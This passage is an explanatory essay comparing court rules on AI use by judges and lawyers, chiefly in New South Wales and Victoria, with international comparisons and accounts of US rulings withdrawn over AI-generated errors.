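# Why institutions restrict AI more tightly for decision-makers than for advocates

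## Deciders, advocates and advisers, and what an AI rule can restrict

Since 2023, courts, government offices, health insurers and scientific publishers have written rules on how people may use AI in their work, and many of these rules depend on a person's role. A judge and a lawyer in the same case often work under different limits, as do the author of a scientific paper and its reviewer. Decision-makers usually face tighter limits than advocates.

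Courts in New South Wales, Australia, for example, restrict judges' use of generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) more tightly than lawyers' use. A lawyer may use it to draft written submissions, which set out a party's legal argument, but must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The verification requirement comes from a Supreme Court practice note, which the District Court of New South Wales adopted in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). Chief Justice A. S. Bell's *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* (2024) bar judges from using generative AI even to proofread a draft judgment. Bell also signed the Supreme Court practice note. Victoria and Queensland have separate documents for court users and judges too, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list kept by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession.

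### Three roles

A decider is a person or body whose decision binds others, such as a judge, a benefits officer, an insurer's reviewer or an arbitrator. An advocate argues for one side before a decider. Lawyers do this for a living, but people also act as advocates when they apply for a pension, submit a scientific paper to a journal or, as doctors, ask an insurer to pay for an operation. An adviser, such as a judge's law clerk or a peer reviewer who reports to a journal's editor, makes recommendations without taking a side and has no power to bind anyone.

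The distinction between deciders and advisers is much older than AI. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, however capable, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Delegation here means letting someone or something else make a judgment that the office-holder was appointed to make. A judge who signs a clerk's memo without thinking about it has delegated in this sense, even without any AI. Judges may take help, and the main difficulty is telling when that help has become the decision. This is especially hard with writing. The commission, which advises the government of Victoria on law reform, cites an Australian judge, Justice Gillard, for the view that the duty to state reasons exists partly to focus the judge's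 mind on the issues. If he is right, a judge who delegates the writing of the reasons also delegates some of the thinking.

Roles depend more on the occasion than on the person. A doctor treating a patient decides, with the patient, what care to recommend, but becomes an advocate when the bill goes to an insurer. The insurer decides whether to pay for that care through utilization review, a process described in Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*. Software firms sell AI tools mostly to one side or the other, a split reflected in the title of Collins (2026), *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization*. Prior authorization is the approval an insurer gives before treatment starts.

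Doctors also work for insurers. The American Medical Association's *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022) addresses physicians who decide on coverage for a health plan. It holds them to a physician's core obligations, including advocacy for patients, while asking that all of the plan's members receive fair and equal consideration. The same doctor can therefore request care for one patient and refuse it to another doctor's patient. Arizona wrote the reviewing role into law with a 2025 bill that requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before an insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A rule that said only "doctors may use AI" would not distinguish between doctors requesting care and doctors deciding whether to cover it.

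The three roles do not cover everyone. A witness makes no binding decisions and, in theory, argues for no one, yet the New South Wales practice note forbids using generative AI to produce the content of a witness statement, because the statement should contain the witness's own knowledge. So power over others cannot be a court's only reason to limit AI, and sometimes the court wants to be sure whose thinking a document contains.

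### Tasks, tools, disclosure and penalties

An AI rule can restrict which tasks a person may do with AI and which tools they may use, require them to disclose that use, and specify what happens to them if the output is wrong.

Most public argument is about task limits, which close parts of a job to AI, and courts set these limits in very different places. In New York, an advisory committee to the state's courts concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026). The High Court of Kerala, in India, bars generative tools from decision-making and legal reasoning in the district courts but allows them for translation and administration, with verification (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended banning AI for judicial decision-making but not for "supportive uses". The state's highest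 court has since issued its own guidelines (Carolino, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*, 2026). Rules permit supportive uses, such as search, chronologies and proofreading, on the theory that the decision stays with the human. That theory does not settle which uses are allowed, since New York's committee would let a judge use AI for a first draft, while Bell will not let one use it to look for typing errors.

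A tool limit concerns the product. The New York court system has an office that approves AI tools, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A New York judge with an approved tool therefore still has to ask whether to use AI for the task at all. Tool limits often protect confidential information. Judges in England and Wales may not type private information into a public chatbot. Lawyers in New South Wales may not feed subpoenaed documents to an AI program unless the supplier keeps the material confidential and does not train its models on it. Judges and lawyers face similar limits here, which makes sense because a leak does the same harm whoever causes it.

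Under a disclosure duty, a person may use AI but has to say so. Colombia requires judges and court staff to state whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision. New Zealand tells its judges that they need not disclose the use of a chatbot, and the guidance for England and Wales treats AI as one more piece of preparatory research, which judges do not generally have to describe. American lawyers have had it harder. After a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for filing citations that a chatbot had made up, judges in several federal districts ordered lawyers to disclose generative AI and certify that they had checked its output. On disclosure, then, an advocate can be under the heavier duty. (A judge in Wellington and a lawyer in Texas make a poor pair, though. The comparison means something only inside one legal system.)

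Penalties apply only after a mistake has been made. In Tasmania, a lawyer who ignores the Supreme Court's AI guidelines may face disciplinary proceedings or an order to pay legal costs personally, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*. Judges rarely face such penalties for their mistakes. An appeal court corrects the decision, if somebody appeals. But a judge's mistake may be more serious. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told Axios that judges have to be more thoughtful with these tools than lawyers, because when a judge signs an order with something wrong in it, "that's the law" (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026).

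A court can be stricter with judges in some ways and with lawyers in others. Suppose it forbids judges to draft with AI, holds judges and lawyers to the same list of approved tools, and requires only lawyers to disclose their AI use and pay fines for violations. It is stricter with judges on tasks, equally strict with both on tools, and stricter with lawyers on disclosure and penalties. These results don't reduce to a single score, and the four kinds of restriction also affect one another. Someone who may not use AI at all has nothing to disclose, so the lack of a disclosure duty can be a sign of a strict rule. A sweeping ban that nobody enforces may also restrain a judge less than a mild duty backed by a fine restrains a lawyer. A comparison therefore has to assess each kind of restriction separately and then consider the results together.

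### How a language model drafts, and how its errors get through

Language models prompted nearly all of these rules. A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. To draft something, the program assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A page of legal argument takes several hundred rounds. Recent models also produce long stretches of working before they answer, and many can search a database, but they still generate text one piece at a time.

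A hallucination is false content, such as an invented court case, that a model presents as fact. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, models hallucinate because they produce likely text, which may not be correct. Legal citations are easy to hallucinate because they have a rigid form (two names, a volume, a page and a year), which a model can fill with believable parts even when no such case exists. By July 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had found more than 1,700 cases involving hallucinated AI content, according to Axios.

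An invented case does damage only if somebody relies on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1990s. It is a separate problem from hallucination because the fault lies with the reader rather than the text. It matters to rule-writers because their favourite safeguard is human sign-off, a requirement that a person approve an AI output before it takes effect, and the value of sign-off depends on how carefully that person checks. The New South Wales practice note guards against a related shortcut by forbidding lawyers to verify their citations solely with another generative AI program.

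This worry is practical because judges already use AI tools. In a survey by Northwestern University researchers, about 60 percent of 112 US federal judges said they used at least one AI tool, and just over 22 percent used one weekly or daily.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

An AI system first passed the American bar exam in 2023, about three years before the R Street Institute's *Due Processing* described the country's courts as pulled between overconfidence and risk aversion. The systems of that period could write like lawyers, but their citations could not be trusted. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models hallucinated in 58 to 88 percent of legal queries and tasks. Error rates this high were reason enough to keep AI out of judgments, without any theory of judicial office.

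In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A woman is badly hurt in a car driven by her friend. Her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000, and the judge must choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000 at the time of the experiment, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the state in which the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both friends lived. The designers also swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied which party was more likeable, making eight versions in all.

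The judges reached the outcome that the designers counted as correct 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time, and the older GPT-4.1 reached it 50 percent of the time. Posner and Saran found no hallucinations or logical errors in GPT-5's written reasons.

The experiment is limited to one dispute, and the file contained every statute and precedent that the two sides cited, so the model never had to search for cases, which is where invented ones tend to come from. The larger difficulty is deciding which answers are "correct". Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were wrong, since the standard there gives a judge discretion, the legal freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. The experiment behind *Judge AI* raises the same problem more sharply. In a simulated war crimes appeal, 31 federal judges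 went easier on a defendant who had shown regret and worked for reconciliation, although the law gave this no weight on the question before them. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's conduct. Whether that made it a better or worse judge is open to argument. Posner and Saran conclude that whether AI can replace judges may depend "less on AI's progress than on jurisprudential puzzles", meaning old disputes about what judges are for.

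In 2026, then, accuracy alone no longer settles whether a decision-maker may use AI. A court that kept AI out of its judgments because it was unreliable must now either drop the ban as AI improves or find another reason for it. Many courts and lawyers already had another reason. When the Victorian Law Reform Commission consulted them, all supported a ban on AI in judicial decision-making. Some supported it for the present and the foreseeable future, but most thought the ethical objections would remain even if the technology developed. Stephen Gageler, Chief Justice of Australia, had said that a model trained on the country's law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, answers this kind of point by distinguishing between predicting how a case will come out, simulating the text of a judgment,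 and exercising judgment. On her view, the question is who may decide, because only exercising judgment is a judge's work and how a judge decides matters as much as what the decision contains.

People give two kinds of reasons for stricter limits on deciders. Those who cite error argue that a decider's mistakes do more harm than an advocate's, or are more likely to go uncorrected, so a decider should rely less on a fallible tool. Those who cite authority argue that the power to bind other people belongs to someone whom an institution has appointed and can call to account, so handing the judgment to a machine would be wrong even if the machine made no mistakes. Schlegel's worry about the signed order is a reason of error, and it weakens as models improve. The Supreme Court of Victoria gave a reason of authority when it told the commission that judging is "a fundamentally human endeavour",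 and better test scores would not answer that objection.

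## Separate AI rules for judges and lawyers in two Australian states

New South Wales and Victoria have separate AI documents for the people who bring cases to court and the judges who decide them. In New South Wales, Chief Justice Bell's Practice Note SC Gen 23 has bound lawyers and people who represent themselves since 3 February 2025, and his guidelines for judges date from 21 November 2024. The Supreme Court of Victoria issued Practice Note SC Gen 25 for "court users" and guidelines for judicial officers on the same day, 14 May 2026. Victoria's County Court soon issued its own pair, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers*. Each pair covers a single court system, so its rules for judges and lawyers can be compared fairly.

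The New South Wales practice note may change. Bell (2025) opened a review of it in *Use of Generative AI* on 17 November 2025 and asked lawyers for comments by 18 December. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession still listed it as under review on 9 June 2026. Other courts have kept adopting it. The Local Court of New South Wales's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted it from 12 January, along with any later amendments.

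### New South Wales

Lawyers have a good deal of freedom under the practice note, whose text the District Court of New South Wales reprints. They may use generative AI to build chronologies, indexes and witness lists, to summarise documents and transcripts, and to prepare briefs and written submissions. Bell exempts from the note programs that merely correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format, as well as ordinary search engines and legal databases that use machine learning to search legislation and judgments. Lawyers who use AI to write submissions must state in the document that they have checked the citations and the references to evidence, so in practice the court learns that they used it.

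Judges may use AI for less than lawyers may. In the *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, Bell tells judges not to use generative AI to formulate reasons, or to assess or analyse evidence before writing them. No part of a draft judgment may go into a generative program, even one that keeps its data private. Judges may use AI for "secondary legal research purposes or any other purpose", as long as they check the results closely and still do their own research by traditional methods. Bell does not define secondary research, but he probably means research in textbooks and articles, which lawyers call secondary sources.

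A lawyer may ask a program to summarise three days of testimony. Bell does not mention summaries in the judges' guidelines, but a judge who asked for the same summary would probably break the rule against analysing evidence, because choosing what goes into a summary of testimony means deciding which testimony matters. A judge could still ask for a summary of a long journal article.

The judges' limits are tighter, but Bell words them more softly, with "should not" where the practice note for lawyers has "must not". The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) also announced that it had amended its rules of civil procedure to match parts of the practice note, but the judges' guidelines have no such backing.

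The New South Wales guidelines provide for disclosure to judges but don't require judges to disclose anything to the parties. Judges should require their associates, researchers and tipstaves (judges' personal attendants) to say when they use generative AI for research. They may also require lawyers and litigants to disclose their use of it and explain how they verified the result. Bell also lists warning signs for judges to look for, such as repetitive language, citations that lead nowhere and spelling from another country.

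### Victoria

The Supreme Court of Victoria gives its judges more freedom to use AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers*, it forbids them to use generative AI for judicial decision-making but allows them to use AI to organise and find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies from them, help with legal research, and proofread. The court says these uses do not replace reading or listening to the evidence and submissions. For anything related to a case, judges and their staff may use only tools that the court has approved.

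Lawyers in Victoria may choose their own AI tools if they protect confidential information. In its practice note, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) holds them responsible for everything they file and requires "meaningful human control" over the checking. Lawyers may not rely on one AI tool to check another's output, but they may read the original judgment inside an AI product. Those who file unverified AI output risk being referred to their regulator and ordered to pay costs themselves.

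The court has made it less clear whether a judge may draft with AI. Its 2024 guidelines stated that AI was not used to "develop or prepare reasons for decision". Representatives of the court told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that this statement might need revisiting as the technology developed, and the 2026 guidelines omit it. The new guidelines do not list drafting as a permitted use, but the list is open-ended. A judge could argue that having a program write up the undisputed history of a building contract decides nothing, though a colleague could answer that choosing which facts to recount is part of deciding.

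| Task | Lawyer, New South Wales | Judge, New South Wales | Lawyer, Victoria | Judge, Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of case material | Yes | Probably not, if it covers evidence | Yes, with checking | Yes, but must still read the material |
| Legal search | Yes; legal databases fall outside the note | Yes, for secondary research, with checking | Yes, with checking | Yes, as an aid |
| Draft | Submissions, with a statement that the references check out | No reasons for judgment | Yes, with checking | Not for decision-making; drafting of reasons not mentioned |
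| Proofread | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Affidavit | No, apart from preparatory work | Does not arise | Yes, with "particular caution" | Does not arise |

Many lawyers may not know these rules. The commission reported in *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* that only 29.1 percent of 1,887 Victorian lawyers surveyed in 2025 had read the court guidelines then in force. Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Lack of uniformity’* that a Federal Court judge complained in August 2026 of a "lack of uniformity" in how well Australian judges understand AI and its risks.

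### Affidavits

The New South Wales ban on AI-generated witness statements also covers character references and affidavits, which are written statements that a witness swears or affirms to be true. Nobody may use generative AI to write these documents, or even to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what the witness has to say, and each document must include a statement that nobody did. Bell permits "merely preparatory" work, and in exceptional cases a witness can ask the court's permission to use AI for an attachment. Expert witnesses need permission before they draft any part of a report with generative AI. If they get it, they must identify those parts and normally attach a record of how they used the tool, including their prompts.

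So the same lawyer may let an AI program write her argument but not her client's evidence. Her role is the same for both, but the documents serve different purposes. Submissions present the best case for a client, and a barrister need not believe them. An affidavit has value only as one person's own account.

Bell's rule for judges is easier to understand when compared with his rule for affidavits than with his rule for submissions. Representatives of Victoria's County Court described a judge's reasons to the commission as "the essential personal account of a decision maker's process". If so, a judgment resembles testimony about how the judge reached the result, and using AI to polish it is suspect for the same reason as using AI to polish a witness statement.

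Victoria fits this explanation less well. Its Supreme Court does not ban AI from affidavits or expert reports, but it asks for "particular caution" with both and requires witnesses' final statements to reflect their own knowledge and words. English courts also seem to be moving towards openness about experts' AI use. According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), a judge there told expert witnesses in November 2026 to be transparent about their AI use, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body.

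### Proofreading, and the line between help and decision

The two states disagree most plainly about whether judges may use AI to proofread, which New South Wales bans. Justice Perry of the Federal Court of Australia argued for the New South Wales position in a 2024 speech, saying that "AI has no place in the expression of judicial reasoning" because even limited use could damage public confidence in judges. The Victorian Bar, which represents the state's barristers, wanted the same ban in Victoria. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, has also warned that a tool which rewrites a judgment for clarity may alter its legal meaning. A language model can easily do this because it corrects a text by generating it again, and a changed "may" or "must" is easy to miss.

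The Canadian Judicial Council, by contrast, treats proofreading by an assistant and the use of grammar checkers as ordinary support rather than decision-making. Gageler announced that the High Court, Australia's highest court, would run a pilot in 2025 to test closed AI programs for editing judgments, a use of AI that Bell tells every judge in New South Wales to avoid. Gageler explained that the tool "is not to generate the original script; it is to improve".

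A ban on AI in "judicial decision-making" is harder to follow than a ban on proofreading because the term is hard to define, and the commission struggled with it. Tania Sourdin, an Australian law professor, distinguishes technology that informs and supports people in the justice system, technology that replaces work people used to do, and technology that changes the form of justice itself. The commission classed searching for cases, correcting grammar, assembling documents, writing chronologies and summarising as supportive. It advised caution when a judge uses AI to restructure or translate material. It thought the ban should cover AI that evaluates a case or predicts its outcome, and AI "assistants" that check and comment on a judge's drafts. These assistants do something close to proofreading, which the commission would allow.

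The commission recommended that courts keep lists like this out of their guidelines, because new products would soon make them outdated. The variety of rules abroad supports that recommendation. For legal research, the guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI, Hong Kong and New Zealand call for extra care, and Utah permits it. The Supreme Court of Victoria listed permitted uses anyway. That seems the better choice for a judge who has to decide a case soon, because simply permitting "supportive uses" would leave each judge to guess what that covers, and the court has promised to review its list.

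No list of tasks can completely settle which uses of AI are acceptable for a judge. Bennett Moses describes a scale of decreasing human involvement in the decision, while others see two separate categories. A judge who barely understands a tool and trusts its output is, in her words, "very close to Judge AI", even if the tool only wrote a summary. One judge might use a transcript summary to find the pages she then reads, while another might use the same summary instead of reading them. The Victorian guidelines forbid the second practice, but nobody outside the judge's office could easily detect it.

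Chief Justice Richard Niall of the Supreme Court of Victoria described the court's AI trials in a May 2026 speech, which the court published. Participating judges and staff found AI most useful on material they already knew, where it helped them find a particular passage again faster. They learned to avoid tasks that needed perfect accuracy and to prefer output that helped a person check it. These were early impressions from a pilot, and Niall gave no error rates or time savings.

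### How the Victorian commission reached its recommendation

Victoria's Attorney-General gave the commission its terms of reference in May 2024. The commission published a consultation paper that October, received 29 submissions, and held 49 consultations with 52 people and organisations, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*. The commission heard from the state's courts and main tribunal, prosecutors, barristers, solicitors, legal academics, the state's information commissioner, human rights bodies and Microsoft. It also held a workshop with 15 community legal centres, which give free legal help.

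Groups that usually disagree, such as prosecutors and legal aid lawyers, unanimously supported a ban on AI in judicial decision-making. That agreement is impressive but limited as evidence, because most of those consulted work in the legal system, and judges and lawyers have a professional interest in keeping judging human. Public opinion seems less settled. Niall cited a 2025 survey about state courts in the United States in which 51 percent agreed that AI would hurt the courts by adding mistakes and making decisions harder to trust, while 31 percent expected it to make courts more efficient. The survey question was broader than whether an AI should decide cases.

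The consultation changed some minds about guidelines. The Supreme Court of Victoria first told the commission that it did not plan to issue AI guidelines for judges and expected to deal with problems case by case. It issued them about seven months after the commission's report. In the court's announcement, Niall described the guidelines as an assurance that AI will aid judges and not replace them.

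Some of the commission's reasons for the ban apply to anyone in the justice system. Models make errors and invent sources, people defer to their output, lawyers and judges may lose skills they no longer practise, and biased data can produce biased results. These are good reasons for care, but they don't by themselves explain why judges should face tighter limits than lawyers.

Other reasons concern judges in particular. A model reproduces patterns in its training data, so the commission feared that AI judgments would repeat past decisions and stop the development of the common law, the part of the law that judges build up case by case. Judges must also be independent of outside influence, and a private company that supplies a decision-making tool could influence many cases at once through its technical choices. A lawyer openly takes a side, so a similar influence on her work is less worrying.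 But the worry about suppliers may justify careful control of tools more than a complete ban, because a court could build its own tools or inspect the ones it uses.

The commission's remaining reasons concern the nature of judging. Judges must explain their decisions, partly so that the parties can see that the judge understood their arguments and an appeal court can find mistakes. A judge who cannot say how a tool reached its output cannot fully explain a decision that relies on it. The commission added that AI cannot understand morality or human emotion, and that people may not accept its decisions as legitimate. It also drew on a study of 12 judges in the United Kingdom, who thought that a human judge can give people a sense of dignity and closure that a machine cannot. The study recorded the judges' own views, so it could not show whether litigants feel the same.

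The commission suggested that Victoria may wish to consider AI-assisted online dispute resolution for some matters if courts can sufficiently reduce inaccuracy, bias and opacity. It had heard that such tools might suit small consumer claims, or large numbers of simple disputes that leave little discretion. But someone who thinks that only a human may bind another person has no obvious reason to make an exception for small claims. The exception suggests that the commission's case for the ban rests partly on the risk of error, even though most of the people it consulted expected their ethical concerns to remain even if the technology improved.

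### Gageler's prediction and Bennett Moses's argument

The commission took seriously the possibility that models will become good enough to challenge the ban. In the July 2025 interview where he said a model could write a convincing High Court judgment, Gageler also predicted that its "predictive power" would approach or surpass an individual judge's, either then or within two years. According to Lawyers Weekly's *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, said in August 2026 that he worried at night that AI might one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges, and equally learned ones.

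The commission contrasted Gageler's prediction with Bennett Moses's argument that judging differs from both prediction and simulation. She had made that argument before he spoke, in a 2023 talk that she published the following year, and had already imagined a machine whose judgments no critical reader could tell from a human's. She compares judging to an election. Even if election-day polls became so accurate that they almost never differed from the official count, she argues, we would still hold the election, because what matters is the choice that voters make at that moment. In the same way, a perfect forecast of what a judge would decide is not a decision by the judge.

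The comparison between judges and voters is imperfect because a judge has to apply the law, which in many cases already favours one side. Voters may choose whomever they like, so no correct result exists before they vote. The argument is therefore stronger where a judge has real discretion, such as in sentencing, than where a statute clearly settles the matter.

Apart from the election analogy, Bennett Moses argues that a judge lives under the law she applies and could in principle stand trial under it, which gives her a reason not to use her power arbitrarily, whereas an AI system cannot go to prison in any meaningful sense. Bennett Moses repeated the point in Inside UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), and gave the example of *Mabo*, in which Australia's High Court rethought how the law treats colonial settlement. An AI system that faithfully followed the earlier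 precedents would have kept the old rule.

Gageler has not drawn a final conclusion from his prediction. AAP's *Unsustainable* reported that he has asked "Why and how much do we value the humanity of the law?" and whether keeping that humanity requires human judgment. He thinks Australian courts have no option but to engage with AI while they work out the answers.

### Eight other court systems

The commission surveyed other countries' rules in *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. The table below covers eight court systems from its October 2025 report and adds the 2026 view of New York's advisory committee. "Filers" are the lawyers and litigants who submit documents. "None listed" means the commission mentions no rule, though one may exist.

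| Court system | What judges may do | What judges must disclose | What filers may do | What filers must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (April 2025) | Summarise, write presentations, do administrative work; guidance advises against legal research and analysis | Generally nothing | Use AI responsibly | Generally nothing, depending on context |
| Federal Court of Canada | No automated tools in making judgments without public consultation first | None listed for individual cases | Use AI | AI-generated content |
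| New Zealand | Summarise, write speeches, do administrative work; take extra care with research and analysis | Nothing | Use AI | Only if the court asks |
| Colombia | Use AI as support, never in place of the decision | Whether, how and with which tools they used AI | None listed | None listed |
| Kerala (district courts) | Translate and do administrative work; no findings, orders or judgments | None listed, but courts must record each use and how a person verified it | None listed | None listed |
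| Illinois (state courts) | Use AI, while remaining responsible for decisions | None listed | Use AI | Nothing |
| California | Use AI, but keep confidential information out of public tools | Should consider disclosing AI use in content for the public | Use AI | In some federal district courts, any use in research or drafting, with a certificate of accuracy |
| New York (state courts) | Draft with approved tools, but not delegate judgment | None listed | Use AI within their professional duties | None listed |

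Canada's Federal Court is the clearest case in which lawyers must disclose AI use and judges need not. The court as a whole has promised to consult the public before it uses automated tools in judgments, but litigants cannot learn from that promise whether a particular judge used AI. The commission nevertheless counted it as a disclosure requirement for judges. It also cited an Illinois statement about pleadings as a sign that judges there need not disclose AI use, although the parties file pleadings. Without the Canadian entry, only Colombia and the Vatican remain on the commission's list of places where judges must disclose.

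California's rules for judges and lawyers also need careful comparison, because they apply in different court systems. The judicial standard covers state court judges, while the orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use come from federal courts in California. A lawyer in one of those federal courts may have a heavier duty than a state judge.

In both Australian states, lawyers have a heavier duty than judges to disclose AI use. Lawyers in Victoria must be ready to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how they checked them, but no rule entitles them to ask a judge for the same information. Other places treat judges and lawyers alike or require more of judges. In England and Wales, neither judges nor filers normally have to disclose AI use, and Illinois tells its courts not to require disclosure from filers. Colombia requires disclosure from judges and court staff. In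 South Korea, guidelines from a research society within the judiciary call on judges to give sufficient information about their AI use in criminal matters that significantly affect the defence.

The Supreme Court of Victoria defended this arrangement to the commission. It opposed disclosure where AI had only supported a decision, because the "Court's reasons for decision stand on their own" and an appeal can correct any error in them. One could make a similar argument for lawyers, since a submission can also be judged by whether its cases exist and support its point. A better defence of the difference is that a judge reads submissions from many lawyers and needs to know where to look for invented cases.

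The court's defence also conflicts with the argument for the ban. If, as Bennett Moses holds, how a judge decides matters as much as what the judge decides, then a well-reasoned judgment does not prove that the judge decided the case properly, and the losing party has some claim to know how the judge used AI. A working group of the New York City Bar, a lawyers' association, said that disclosure by judges would also let the parties object to an inappropriate tool and help appeal courts review the decision. The group recommended seriously considering making disclosure a duty under judges' ethics rules.

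The commission advised against requiring individual judges to disclose supportive uses of AI, but recommended that courts publish an inventory of the AI tools they make available to judges. Litigants could then learn which tools a judge might have used, but not whether the judge used one in their case. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, asks for more in its draft guidelines for courts. It says judges who use a chatbot to draft a ruling should disclose this, put the chatbot's text in quotation marks and cite it as a source.

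## What happens when a judge or a lawyer relies on false AI output

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and factual errors in them. Both judges later admitted that their staff had used AI. Courts had already been fining American lawyers for the same kind of mistake for two years.

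### Two withdrawn rulings

Neals was hearing a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company, and on 30 June he issued an opinion refusing to dismiss it. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him with complaints about the opinion, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had apparently never made, credited quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and misstated how earlier cases had ended. The day after the lawyers wrote, Neals had the opinion taken off the public record, with a note saying it had been "entered in error". In August he issued a new one that again refused to dismiss the case. The false material therefore doesn't seem to have changed the result, but the parties went seven weeks without a ruling they could rely on.

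Wingate's order had more immediate force because it temporarily stopped Mississippi from enforcing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said the order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute, and cited sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the file. Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it and later called the mistakes "clerical".

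Neither judge publicly confirmed that AI was involved until Grassley asked. Neals (2025) then wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file. Both judges said that an early draft was published without going through the usual checks, which include several readings and citation-checking software.

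On this account, the AI's errors went uncaught because no one read the draft carefully. Neither letter explains how an unchecked draft came to be issued in a judge's name.

Neals had already banned generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, but he had told his staff only orally, and an intern disobeyed. He has since put the ban in writing and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final version. Wingate's procedure should catch an invented case whatever its origin, while a ban works only if staff obey it.

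Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the staff member concerned, but neither said what it was. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, published before the judges admitted the AI use, reported that neither was likely to face discipline. No disciplinary order against either seems to have become public since.

Grassley's letter wrongly complained that Neals's second opinion never mentioned the first. Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did, but the footnote mentions only a "preliminary draft" issued inadvertently, so a reader of the final opinion would not learn that AI had played any part.

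### What the federal courts told their judges

The federal judiciary sent interim AI guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, after both faulty rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Senator Grassley as a set of general suggestions. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and advises extreme caution when using AI on new legal questions. It recommends that users check all AI output independently and consider whether to disclose their use, and it reminds judges that they remain accountable for the work.

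These limits are weak compared with those in New South Wales. The guidance lets each judge set the rules for his or her own chambers, and the rules differ widely. Neals forbids his staff to research or draft opinions with generative AI but has no rule on its use by the lawyers who appear before him. His chambers therefore face a tighter limit on the tasks they may give to AI than those lawyers do, but he set that limit himself.

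### How a lawyer answers

American lawyers have had national ethics guidance on generative AI since 2024, when the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512. *From Process to Evidence* explains that, under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for trusting the results. The opinion does not rule out using AI for any part of a lawyer's job.

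Most of the power courts have over lawyers comes from the lawyers' signatures on filings. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge can penalise a lawyer whose filing does not meet this standard. In 2026, New York's state courts adopted a similar model rule for AI, which individual judges may apply. Under this rule, signers certify that they have carefully reviewed the document and made sure it contains no fabricated cases. The same applies to people who represent themselves.

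*Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, a ruling of 13 March 2026 by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Tennessee and three nearby states, explains in unusual detail how a court can respond to false citations. Writing for the court, Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs that two lawyers had filed in a dispute that began at a town fireworks show. The court had ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every case they cited, and to say who wrote the briefs, how they checked them and whether they used generative AI. The lawyers refused and called the order void, partly because no judge had signed it.

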